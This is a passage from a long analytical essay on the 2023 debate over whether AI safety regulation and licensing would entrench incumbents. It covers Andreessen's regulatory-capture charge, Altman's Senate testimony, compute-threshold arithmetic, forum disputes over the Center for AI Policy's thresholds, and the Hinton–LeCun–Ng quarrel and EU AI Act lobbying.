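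One commenter doubted that safety researchers could keep their side of the bargain, because AI frightens people in so many ways that a mass movement to shut it down might form regardless of what the researchers wanted. The movement might also be much stupider without them. Another commenter denied that progress can only be sped up or slowed down as a whole, and argued that the slogans about Covid were crude because the people issuing them assumed that the public was stupid. They announced that masks didn't work when they meant that hospitals needed the limited supply, and then had to announce that masks did work.

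Someone else accepted the idea of a dial but saw no reason to cheer for an AI that might transform the world within the decade, because they thought a short delay would improve the odds. One reply was that many people would not want such a transformation at any time, and that pushing them toward it by pretending they had only two options was "just good old manipulation".

Andreessen gave no sign of wanting to compromise. Shin reported that he was still describing the debate as hysteria at the end of June, and his October manifesto was no more conciliatory. In a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), he argues that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced and that open markets should shape AI. He recorded that conversation just after the essay, and his firm re-released it in January 2026.

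### What the replies left standing

Nobody in these weeks properly answered the claim that limits on speech keep growing, and Mowshowitz partly agreed with it. He thought AI companies were "clamping down pretty hard" on mostly harmless outputs and spoiling valuable uses. He also endorsed a remark by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond that American AI safety had so far been about paternalism and had made nobody safer. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in an interview that he favored free speech so long as nobody got hurt, Mowshowitz replied that defending free speech means accepting that people will get hurt. He thought a free speech principle with an exception for harm would not last.

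That is close to Andreessen's slippery slope argument. It is awkward for a safety advocate, because a rule against helping people make deadlier viruses is also an exception made to prevent harm.

A commenter under *AI #15* expected politics to blur the difference between preventing catastrophe and policing speech. The commenter predicted that people who feared doom would join with people who feared racist chatbots, because both could support many of the same rules, while people who wanted to free AI from "wokeness" would join with those who wanted no restrictions at all. Mowshowitz hoped to keep the issue from splitting the parties but said he wasn't sure how.

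The replies weakened the capture charge the least. Most of them argued that the danger was real or that the people warning of it were sincere, but Andreessen had framed the charge so that it could hold even if both were true. Patel conceded that regulation often backfires, and Mowshowitz admitted that the dial somewhat exists. If anything, both concessions supported the charge.

Some safety researchers shared Andreessen's fear of regulatory capture. Two days after the essay, *AI #15* reported that Krueger was worried about ending up with "pure regulatory capture", mainly because nobody knew how to write a rule that would actually reduce the danger. His reason differs from Andreessen's and is in some ways more troubling. If no test can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, a regulator can require little except what the leading companies already do. Mowshowitz wanted researchers at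 least to work out quickly what a rule should say, so that later research could give it substance. But until that research arrived, somebody would have to interpret the rule, and the large companies would have the most staff to offer for that work.

Mowshowitz found it odd that many people who wanted AI regulation accepted the usual case against regulation but argued that AI was an exception. He wished that everyone watched for regulatory capture this carefully in other industries. He could imagine AI rules that were worse than none, and he expected ordinary politics to produce rules for almost everything except the narrow target he cared about. He suggested, in only one sentence, regulating the inputs to AI systems and considering an exemption for provably narrow systems. This might have spared many small companies.

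A week later, Mowshowitz assessed proposals that Anthropic, a leading AI company, had published for holding AI developers to account. They included audits that would be lightweight and would not undermine competitiveness. Mowshowitz called this "a huge red flag" because it sounded to him like a way of ensuring that the audits did nothing. His objection was to a kind of capture that Andreessen had left out, in which a company weakens the rules. But he warmly agreed with Anthropic that companies should not have to worry about antitrust law when they collaborate on safety. Leading developers coordinating with the government's approval would be close to the cartel that Andreessen had predicted, and Mowshowitz did not explain how officials would distinguish collaboration on safety from collaboration against rivals.

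In the same newsletter, *AI #16*, Mowshowitz comes closest to arguing directly about competition. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had objected that licensing would be unenforceable and stifle competition. Mowshowitz thought both could hardly be true at once, though he allowed that a rule might harm some developers without harming them enough. A commenter replied that legal barriers to opiates in the United States had reduced legal purchases and driven many buyers to illegal dealers. A licensing rule could fail in the same way, because startups that obeyed the law would drop out while developers willing to break it would carry on. The incumbents would then have fewer competitors, and much of the original danger to the public would remain.

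## 2023: which safety researchers wanted licensing and which opposed it

Some safety researchers answered the capture charge by saying that they distrusted licensing too. Krueger and Mowshowitz both voiced doubts about it within days of Andreessen's essay, but their views alone don't establish what the field wanted. Many in the field wrote to governments that year about the policies they wanted, and several of its best-connected organizations wanted licensing or something close to it.

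### How a license can favor incumbents

The objection to licensing is that it may favor incumbents over startups. For example, if a license cost every developer $2 million in tests, paperwork and legal fees, it would take 40 percent of a startup's $5 million training budget but only 0.4 percent of an incumbent's $500 million budget. The incumbent may come out ahead despite the expense, because the license hurts its smaller rival much more. Delay has a similar effect, since a company with other products to sell can survive a six-month wait that would bankrupt a startup with only one.

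The usual answer is to license only the largest models. If the rule in this example covered only training runs that cost more than $100 million, the startup would pay nothing, and a company just over that threshold would pay 2 percent. That removes most of the difference in cost. But the regulator could still refuse permission, and a startup would have to ask for it for the first time when it had grown big enough to threaten the incumbents.

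### Altman at the Senate

The best-known request for licensing came from an incumbent. On May 16, 2023, Senator John Kennedy invited Altman to propose rules for AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also wanted safety tests, such as one for whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and audits by independent experts. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend qualified people. A company that helps choose its own regulator is close to the textbook picture of capture, although Altman made the offer in response to the senator's questions.

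Altman tried to limit the proposal. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing only for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not for what models could do in 2023. He gave his assurance about startups and open-source models in reply to Senator Jon Ossoff, and extended it to smaller-scale researchers. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train leading models, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

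He thought the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computing power used in training, but he would have preferred one based on what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested a model that could help create new biological agents and a model that could persuade or manipulate people. The biological example involves the sort of catastrophe that alignment researchers fear. The persuasion example is harder to defend against Andreessen's censorship charge, because developers would need government permission for persuasive models and officials would have to decide which kinds of persuasion were harmful.

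The other witnesses did not fully agree with Altman. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the large AI companies, wanted something like the Food and Drug Administration, with outside scientists checking a developer's case that a product's benefits outweighed its harms. His example of a worrying product was Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a model use the internet and source code. OpenAI had not made it, and a license that covered it would apply to the kind of small developer Altman wanted to spare. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, so at least one large incumbent was not asking for the cartel that Andreessen described.

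Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent computer scientists to warn of catastrophe, also testified in favor of regulation before the same subcommittee in July.

### The case in "Frontier AI Regulation"

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a much more careful case that same month. Their affiliations were an obvious target for critics. Of the 24 authors, four listed OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one the research lab of Cohere, another AI company. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The others came mostly from universities and policy institutes, among them the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Anderljung worked. Three of the six lead authors worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. According to a note on the first page, neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorsed every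 claim.

By "frontier AI" the authors meant highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They gave three reasons why ordinary product rules would not be enough for such models:

- Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and testers may miss them.
- Developers cannot reliably stop users from misusing a model once it is on the market.
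- Models spread quickly, through open release, imitation or theft. Meta had given researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week people had posted the weights online.

"Frontier AI Regulation" considered several ways to enforce safety standards, from voluntary certification to fines and licenses. A license to deploy a model would resemble the approval a drug needs before sale. A license to develop one would apply earlier, because thieves can steal a model before its release. The paper compared this to the special permission that experimental aircraft need in the United States before testing. It considered licensing justified only for the most dangerous activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate. It said that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

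The paper asks for the rule that Andreessen feared, but it also discusses his objection. The authors warned that a regulator without enough expertise would depend on the companies it supervised, which could lead to capture. They suggested making former regulators wait before working for those companies, rotating staff, using independent experts, and including a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking. They added that even an expert regulator could increase the power of incumbents, and they wanted the rules designed to counteract this, perhaps with subsidies to help smaller developers comply. They also acknowledged that licensing might concentrate power in the licensed companies, and that "narrow political interests" might abuse the government's new authority.

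These passages show that the authors were not naive in the way that Andreessen's Baptists are. The passages are less convincing as a plan, because the authors named the danger of capture but left most of the protection against it to whoever would design the agency. Another part of the paper may even invite capture. To get standards started, the authors proposed that AI developers, working with academics and civil society, try out safety practices that might later become national standards and then legal requirements. *Law Proofing the Future* describes much the same route to an advantage for large companies. In 2023 few other organizations had enough experience with frontier models to propose detailed practices, so the authors may not have had a better option.

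They also favored tighter restrictions on open-weight models than Altman did in his remarks to Ossoff. They called open release an important public good, but thought developers might need to withhold potentially dangerous frontier models until they could show that release was safe. They quoted Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, who wanted the government to say that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world". Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so a license that depends on continued control would effectively ban open release above the licensing threshold.

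The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, likewise asked Congress in July to create a regulator for frontier AI that could enforce minimum standards. The paper also had at least one author from CNAS.

### Pauses, liability and disclosure

Other safety advocates wanted to halt development, which raises the capture problem in a different form. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt. Neither proposal seems to favor the leading companies much, since they would have had to stop first while others caught up. But a long halt could have protected OpenAI, because nobody would have been allowed to build a better model than the one it was already selling.

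The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* includes recommendations to the Senate that rely on courts instead of licensing. The institute wanted developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems to be strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. For somewhat less capable systems, a court would presume negligence unless the developer proved otherwise. Under liability rules, no official decides who may enter the market, so incumbents have no licensing office to capture. Liability can still favor incumbents, because a large company can pay a judgment or buy insurance that a startup can't afford. Developers of open-weight models would have particular reason to worry, since they might have to pay for what strangers did with copies they no longer controlled.

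A milder approach was to require developers to tell the government what they were doing. In its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, sent to the White House science office, GovAI asked for reports on large training runs. It also argued that making AI more democratic does not have to mean releasing the weights of frontier models. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), the June submission that Mowshowitz had criticized for its lightweight audits, focused on tests and an auditing framework.

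Reporting is much less burdensome than applying for permission, and it gives officials no power to turn a competitor away. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 took this approach, requiring reports on models trained with more computing power than any before them. Some advocates saw this as only a beginning. A commentary in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, complained that building an apartment block received more public oversight than building a frontier model. Opponents of licensing could reasonably worry that reporting was the first step toward it, since supporters of disclosure, including GovAI's researchers, often wanted licensing later.

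### Opponents within the safety community

1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, made the most developed objection from inside these circles in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, which had appeared by early July 2023. It consists of four short stories about a future in which the United States regulates AI heavily.

In one scenario, a safety researcher named Alice suspects that a new model has dangerous capabilities, but her manager makes her work on a slight weakness in recognizing people with facial tattoos because the regulator won't approve the model until she fixes it. In another, a team can't get computing power for a harmless safety experiment, while large laboratories and defense contractors get theirs by filling out a form designed for companies like them. In a third, the United States bans most AI work, and researchers continue it in countries that care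 less about safety.

In the last story, two unemployed men, one of whom used to work on open-source AI, recall a law that banned training a model above a certain size without a license. It made the useful open-weight models illegal, so everyone had to buy AI from three large incumbents. The companies' profits doubled, and they spent the money building still more powerful systems until they ran most of the economy.

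This is Andreessen's capture argument with a different conclusion, one that is worse for a safety researcher. Yandle's environmentalists could accept Weyerhaeuser's profits because those profits didn't harm the owls. But if the danger comes from the leading AI companies, a rule that enriches them also funds what reformers fear. Someone who believes AI could cause a catastrophe therefore has more reason than Andreessen does to worry about capture.

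The stories are fiction and don't show how likely any of this is. 1a3orn presented them as patterns, some incompatible with each other, and expected more than one to occur if heavy regulation passed. 1a3orn also offered real parallels, such as an environmental law that, as enforced, has exemptions to speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable projects. The last story also depends on the premise that open-weight models would otherwise have kept the large companies in check. A supporter of licensing could reply that the large companies might outgrow everyone anyway, and that a regulator would at least be able to stop them.

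*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another forum post from that summer, predicted that companies would pass off new and more dangerous models as slightly improved old ones to avoid the cost of certifying them again, as Boeing had done with its 737 MAX airliner. In September, Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the open-source group EleutherAI, argued in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum that pausing AI would backfire, partly by moving research to countries with laxer rules.

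People outside the safety camp made related objections, which strengthen the case against licensing but don't show that safety researchers opposed it. Kapoor and Narayanan, whose criticism of licensing Mowshowitz had disputed, doubted much of the talk of catastrophe. The essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that restricting access to powerful models would leave them to people rich enough to train their own or unscrupulous enough to steal them, and that these groups could become more powerful than any state.

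Some supporters of regulation said they knew these risks and favored it anyway. A commenter on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a 2024 post, summed up their position as "regulation often sucks or misfires, but we have to try", because leaving advanced AI unregulated would make disaster even more likely. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that he had seen little writing by these supporters on how regulatory capture might make a catastrophe more likely, and that the subject had seldom come up in his conversations unless he raised it. He also distrusted arguments from desperation. He reasoned that if people who think the world is doomed are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do, so they should be most careful not to ruin humanity's chances if they are wrong.

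Anderljung and colleagues had thanked Ngo for feedback, so he would have known that they discussed capture. But they discussed it as a source of rules biased toward industry and did not ask, as 1a3orn had, whether a captured agency might speed up the most dangerous work. On that narrower point, Ngo's complaint seems fair.

### What a high compute threshold spares

Most of these objections would weaken if licensing applied only to a handful of giant companies. Supporters proposed limiting it this way with a compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or calculations, used to train a model. A developer can estimate that number before training begins, whereas nobody can fully test a model's capabilities until it exists.

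The estimate takes one line of arithmetic. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2023, had 70 billion parameters in its largest version and trained on 2 trillion tokens:

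$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}.$$

In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues mentioned $10^{26}$ FLOP as a level that probably exceeded the compute used to train any model up to then. Llama 2 was trained with about 1/120 of that amount. A licensing requirement starting at that level would not have covered Llama 2 or any startup building on it in 2023. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank that also proposed rules only for frontier systems, estimated that such systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that only five to ten American firms produced them. Pointing to small companies' compliance costs therefore did not answer safety researchers who wanted a threshold this high.

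A licensing threshold set in FLOP, the number of calculations used to train a model, becomes a problem as the field advances. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that "frontier AI" can mean either the most advanced models at any given time or all models above some level of risk. If a law covers only the most advanced models, the threshold rises over time and small developers stay below it, but the law stops covering older models that are as dangerous as before. If the law covers every model above a level of risk, the threshold has to fall, because better training methods produce the same capability with fewer calculations.

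A commenter on LessWrong supposed that a model becomes dangerous at $10^{27}$ FLOP with the methods of 2023, and that methods become twice as efficient every year. After ten years, developers would need about a thousandth as much computing power ($2^{10}$ is 1,024), so a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, barely more than Llama 2 used, would produce an equally dangerous model. The commenter thought that any compute threshold low enough to be safe would soon affect most people working with generative AI, and that advocates should say so.

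Anderljung and colleagues saw part of this problem. Their scheme assumed that powerful models would keep needing large amounts of money and hardware. If millions of people could train one, they wrote, governments might do better to regulate how people use such models and to prepare defenses against misuse. The answer to the capture charge is therefore good for the early years of a licensing law but may weaken over time, unless lawmakers are willing to stop requiring licenses for models they once considered dangerous.

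### Thresholds that caught existing models

A threshold also spares small developers only if it is high enough, and several safety groups set theirs too low. The best example is the Center for AI Policy, because its staff defended their numbers in public. The center launched at the end of August 2023 and was funded by private donors and philanthropists. Its executive director, Thomas Larsen, had been a technical safety researcher. It wanted a federal authority to monitor AI hardware and license frontier models, together with strict liability for severe harms. *NAIAC Public Comment* (Larsen, 2023), which presented this program to a federal advisory committee in October, made hardware controls central because computing power was the input that developers found hardest to get.

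The Center for AI Policy's launch announcement on LessWrong drew a long and often angry discussion. The group's proposed law would have covered any model that scored above 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, or crossed one of several other thresholds, such as a trillion training tokens. Yet the group told readers that its rules would not impede the vast majority of AI developers.

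When asked why it had chosen 70 percent, the group replied that it had set the limit just above the 68.9 percent scored by Llama 2, the best open model at the time. It thought regulating weaker models would be pointless when anyone could download Llama 2, but that stronger ones might plausibly serve as a starting point for something dangerous. The group conceded that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but it wanted the government to have authority well before one could.

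The critics replied that people had already modified Llama 2 into dozens of versions that scored above 70 percent but were nowhere near dangerous. They objected even more strongly to the token limit. By the formula above, training the smallest, 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 took only about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a tenth as much as the largest. It would have needed a license anyway, because it had trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. Small models that hobbyists can run at home often train on a lot of data to make up for their size, so the rule would have heavily burdened the people it was supposed to leave alone. One critic searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found 3,276 results for Llama 2.

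Another argued that the new agency would do little to prevent catastrophe because it would face thousands of applications. It might examine each one closely and become so unpopular that Congress abolished it, or it might approve everything without review.

Some of the objections were about speech. One critic expected language and image models to become the main way people express themselves, and thought the proposal would give the government broad power to censor them. When a supporter compared licensing a model to regulating drugs or weapons, an opponent replied that the Constitution's commerce clause does not let the government restrain speech in advance. So Andreessen's objection to bans on publishing code had some support on the alignment researchers' own forum.

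The group softened its proposal. It dropped the limit on training data, promised to exempt open models that were already available, and planned a lower tier in which developers would have to report but not apply for a license. It also offered a fast-track exemption for clearly harmless models. It replaced the claim about the vast majority of developers with a statement that the law would regulate a few laboratories "and people working with their models". Critics thought this still obscured how many people worked with those models, since people had downloaded the most popular version of Llama 2 more than 500,000 times. But the group kept its main aim. It considered open release at the current frontier dangerous and wanted to stop anyone from extending that frontier.

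In January 2024, 1a3orn put this proposal together with several others to rebut a claim then common among safety advocates, that hardly anyone wanted to ban the kind of open model people were already using. The list included these:

- The Center for AI Safety, in a submission to the US Commerce Department, proposed to define powerful systems by any one of several measures, with $10^{23}$ FLOP, 80 billion parameters and 70 percent on MMLU as examples. 1a3orn argued that the accompanying requirements would make open release practically impossible.
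- The Future Society, a think tank that advises European and American officials, proposed demanding rules for models between $10^{23}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP, or between 68 and 88 percent on MMLU. Developers would have to be able to withdraw a model after release, which nobody can do once people have downloaded it.
- The activist group PauseAI wanted approval for training runs above a certain size and gave 1 billion parameters as an example. OpenAI had released a larger model than that, GPT-2, in 2019.
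- Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities, had called on the government to prevent the release of Llama 2.

The numbers support 1a3orn. The largest Llama 2 used more than eight times the $10^{23}$ FLOP in the first two proposals, and its exam score fell inside The Future Society's range by less than a point. The $10^{26}$ figure in *Frontier AI Regulation* is a thousand times higher than $10^{23}$, although supporters of both figures said they were aiming at the most advanced systems. The Center for AI Safety's own suggested numbers did not fit what it told its newsletter readers in the summer of 2023, which was that licensing would probably not affect startups and open-source developers because it would apply only to a handful of systems such as GPT-4.

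Some of the evidence doesn't fully support 1a3orn's conclusion that these groups had tried to criminalize existing models. The Center for AI Safety made its suggestion before Meta released Llama 2, so its proposed limit applied to future releases, though it was low, roughly matching the 2020 model GPT-3. The Center for AI Policy had promised to exempt existing models months before the list appeared. A requirement that open developers can't meet has the effect of a ban, but the people who proposed it may not have noticed. 1a3orn acknowledged that many people interested in AI safety considered such policies a horrible idea.

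The Center for AI Policy again made the most substantial revision. By the time of the list, it was proposing to forbid the open release of models above $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP or 85 percent on MMLU. Llama 2 falls well below both limits. But 1a3orn noted that the compute limit would have covered Falcon 180B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, and that the MMLU limit would have kept open models permanently below GPT-4. The revision was a real concession to hobbyists using existing models, but because it still capped future open models, it was much less of one to a startup that hoped to compete with OpenAI by releasing a better model.

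Later positions were closer to the critics' view of current models but kept open the option of restrictions. MIRI (2024), responding to a government consultation on open weights, accepted that current systems probably did not pose catastrophic risks. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that ran the consultation, recommended that the government monitor open models, gather evidence and keep the ability to restrict them if necessary. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 paper on open-weight models, proposes basing how openly a developer may release each model on the results of a risk assessment. It also reports that developers have no commonly adopted standard for making that decision, so better numerical thresholds had not settled the argument about where to draw the line.

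### How much of the reply survives

Many individual safety researchers opposed licensing, but the groups that wrote to Congress and federal agencies mostly wanted a license, a regulator with similar powers, or disclosure that might lead to one. The opponents mostly wrote on forums, so their number is a poor guide to what lawmakers heard. Many of them also did not share the fear that made licensing attractive. One participant in the Center for AI Policy discussion agreed with nearly all the critics' warnings about capture but doubted that these were the critics' main reasons, since they "basically don't think the problem of AI doom is especially real".

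One exception was another participant in that discussion, who thought catastrophe likely but still considered most of the movement's public and political work quite harmful, partly because it had given AI companies "huge amounts of power and legitimacy". The reply depends on people like this, who had good reason to want strong rules but still saw incumbents benefiting. Krueger is one of the few others.

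Even a longer list of dissenters would not have answered Andreessen, who was arguing about what happens to a rule after sincere people have asked for it. A high threshold answers him better because it changes whom the rule burdens. *Frontier AI Regulation* could fairly claim that its proposal would have cost the startups of 2023 nothing. The Center for AI Safety could not claim this for its suggested limits, nor could the Center for AI Policy for its first draft.

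The Center for AI Policy corrected some of its worst mistakes after strangers pointed them out on a forum, where a hobbyist could argue with the executive director on equal terms. In Congress, the hobbyist would have had to compete for attention with the incumbents' lobbyists, and they would have argued over the details of the rule, which Yandle had said bootleggers care about most.

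## October to December 2023: answers to the "Big Tech plot" claim and to the manifesto

In the last days of October 2023, some of the best-known scientists in AI argued in public about the capture charge. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had co-founded the research team Google Brain, made the charge most bluntly. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes him telling an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to escape open-source competition. Gizmodo reported that Ng objected both to the idea that AI could make humanity extinct and to the conclusion he thought people drew from it, that burdensome licensing would make AI safer.

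Large companies did have reason to fear open source. According to a leaked Google memo quoted by DailyAI, open-source developers were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. A company in that position would gain from a law against releasing open-weight models. But to show that companies were spreading fear to get such a law, Ng needed evidence of their actions as well as a motive.

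Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in May, answered on X on October 31. He wrote that Ng was calling the danger of extinction a big-tech conspiracy, and that this theory did not fit his own decision to leave Google so that he could "speak freely about the existential threat". His departure is good evidence that he was not trying to protect Google's market share, since he could have done that without leaving. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who was giving much the same warning, did not work for a leading AI company either.

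But Ng had accused companies of spreading the fear, and they could do that even if Hinton was sincere. Hinton therefore refuted a broader claim than the one Ng had made. In his newsletter that week, as VentureBeat reported, Ng also made his case without alleging a plot, so Hinton's resignation has no bearing on it. He wrote that his greatest fear was that "overhyped risks" would let lobbyists win regulations that suppressed open source.

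### LeCun's version of the charge

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. In Andreessen's terms, LeCun was casting the two as Baptists and the leaders of AI companies as bootleggers. Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* quotes an earlier post in which LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture.

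LeCun allowed that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk", but he thought they exaggerated it and had a superiority complex that made them think only they should build powerful AI. He was not entirely consistent about their sincerity. VentureBeat also quotes him joking that at least one big company, his own, was "not lying" about the risk, and then adding that he hadn't used the word "lying".

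His concession still matters because it means that his charge, like Andreessen's, doesn't depend on motives. The head of an AI company who honestly believes that only careful companies should train the most powerful models will ask for much the same law as a rival who wants a cartel, so Hinton's sincerity doesn't refute the charge in this form.

LeCun also connected regulatory capture with control over speech. If regulation ended open-source AI, he wrote, a few companies from the American West Coast and China would "control people's entire digital diet". Andreessen had feared that governments and pressure groups would force speech rules on AI companies. LeCun was worried about there being so few companies, a problem that safety researchers could contribute to even if they stayed out of every argument about content. Christiano's distinction between alignment and content moderation therefore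 doesn't answer LeCun's objection.

The word "inadvertently" was only partly fair. Hinton and Bengio did not intend to benefit incumbents, but they openly wanted restrictions on open models. Earlier that month, in a debate under one of LeCun's Facebook posts, Bengio had compared open-sourcing powerful AI to freely distributing dangerous weapons. According to VentureBeat, he accepted that nobody could reduce the risk to zero but thought that restricting access would limit the harm. LeCun replied that people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to do harm. On October 31, Hinton sarcastically proposed that the world open-source nuclear weapons too.

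Hinton's comparison supports LeCun, perhaps more than Hinton realized. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognized five states that already had nuclear weapons and asked the others not to acquire them, so it clearly protected incumbents. Most people think the treaty was worth it anyway, because the alternative was many more nuclear states. If advanced AI is comparably dangerous, a rule that favors a few companies might be worth it too. If LeCun was right that it isn't, the rule would favor those companies without giving the public any protection it needed.

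LeCun thought governments could regulate products, and had to in cases such as driver assistance, but should not regulate research and development, particularly with "arbitrary limits on computation levels". Regulating only products works well enough for a chatbot that runs on a company's own computers, since a regulator can order changes after launch. But a rule that applies only after release would come too late for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

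He also worked for an incumbent, Meta, whose AI strategy relied on open models, so his interest in the outcome was much like Andreessen's. But the charge also came from people with no such interest. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, wrote that belief in existential risk was a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech was using to strengthen its position. She and others thought that talk of extinction distracted the public from copyright theft and lost jobs, issues that venture capitalists don't usually raise.

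### Hassabis, Tegmark and the lobbying in Europe

Hassabis denied LeCun's accusation in a television interview, reported in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He said that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture, and that he wanted the discussion to start well before "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". The interview came days before the British government's international summit on AI safety, when DeepMind was closely advising that government on its approach to AI. His denial is weak evidence against the charge, since he would have made it whether or not the charge was true.

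Hassabis may also have made the censorship charge harder to answer. He named three kinds of risk that governments needed to address: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse of AI by bad actors, and loss of control over very capable systems. Christiano had tried to stop people from conflating these risks, but Hassabis, the head of a leading laboratory, presented misinformation and loss of control as parts of one case for regulation. This matched Andreessen's description of the subject.

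A week earlier, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other academics and experts had published a policy paper in which they asked companies and governments to devote a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety. This was less than the equal effort Hinton had suggested before. Unlike a license with a fixed price, such a rule would not by itself take a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. A startup with a $5 million budget would set aside about $1.7 million, and an incumbent with $500 million about $167 million. But somebody would have to decide what counted as safety. If a company could include work to make its chatbot inoffensive, it might meet much of its quota with content moderation.

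Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, had provoked LeCun's list of names. On October 29 he told LeCun that the arguments for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". He credited those arguments to seven people, beginning with Alan Turing, who died in 1954, long before any AI companies existed. Tegmark thought companies lobbied to escape regulation, whereas LeCun thought they lobbied to obtain it. Within a month, both men had a case in the European Union to argue about.

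European negotiators were finishing the AI Act and had to decide whether it would cover foundation models, which other developers adapt for many uses. Germany, France and Italy proposed to exempt them. Tegmark's organization, the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Protect the EU AI Act* that the aim was presumably to protect two European developers, Aleph Alpha and Mistral. Fortune reported that Mistral cofounder Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until the previous year, was leading the company's lobbying. Tegmark told him on X that former officeholders should stay out of politics related to their old portfolios.

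Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reported that the largest companies were also lobbying against foundation-model rules. This counts against Ng's claim, because companies that wanted strict rules to shut out open source could have supported some. But it doesn't refute him, because a company can resist duties in Brussels that would apply to its present models while recommending licenses in Washington for future ones. Altman had told the Senate that he wanted licenses only for future systems.

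Tegmark himself began to warn about regulatory capture. The Future of Life Institute's *Save the EU AI Act* mentions an interview in which he discussed it as a threat to the law's effectiveness. He meant capture that weakens a rule, which Andreessen had left out. The European case was also unusual because Mistral, the company with a former minister on its side, was a newcomer.

The campaign group ControlAI argued in *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* that the exemption would hurt small companies, because startups building applications would carry the whole regulatory burden, including liability for harm caused by models they hadn't made. Andreessen's argument treats startups as a single group that gains from lighter rules. A startup that trains its own foundation model probably would have gained from the exemption, but one that rents a model from OpenAI might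 have preferred that the law make OpenAI responsible for it.

Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus signed open letters asking for a compromise that kept some rules for foundation models, which Marcus described in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*. When the scientists' quarrel resumed in late November, Marcus declared Tegmark the winner in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, saying that nearly everything Tegmark had said about regulation was true. Marcus was hardly neutral, but the exemption failed, and ControlAI counts that among its achievements. Tegmark's side had therefore shown that safety advocates could oppose some of the companies they were accused of serving, though not that the rules they saved would be good for competition.

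### Ngo's "techno-humanism"

Two other replies argued from the manifesto's own distrust of concentrated power. One was "Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century" by Richard Ngo, who later complained that supporters of AI regulation seldom wrote about capture. He thought Andreessen was right about almost all of human history. In his view, technology and markets had made people healthier and richer than their ancestors could imagine, and officials had often got in the way. He cited a malaria vaccine that spent 23 years in clinical trials, six of them because the World Health Organization wanted further precautions after other regulators had approved it.

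He agreed about power too. Although he shared the fear felt by Andreessen's Baptists, he was plainly not as naive as they were. He wrote that opponents of liberty fail to grapple with how far centralized power is "inevitably captured or subverted", and that even an ideally benevolent government could not compete with billions of people improving their own lives.

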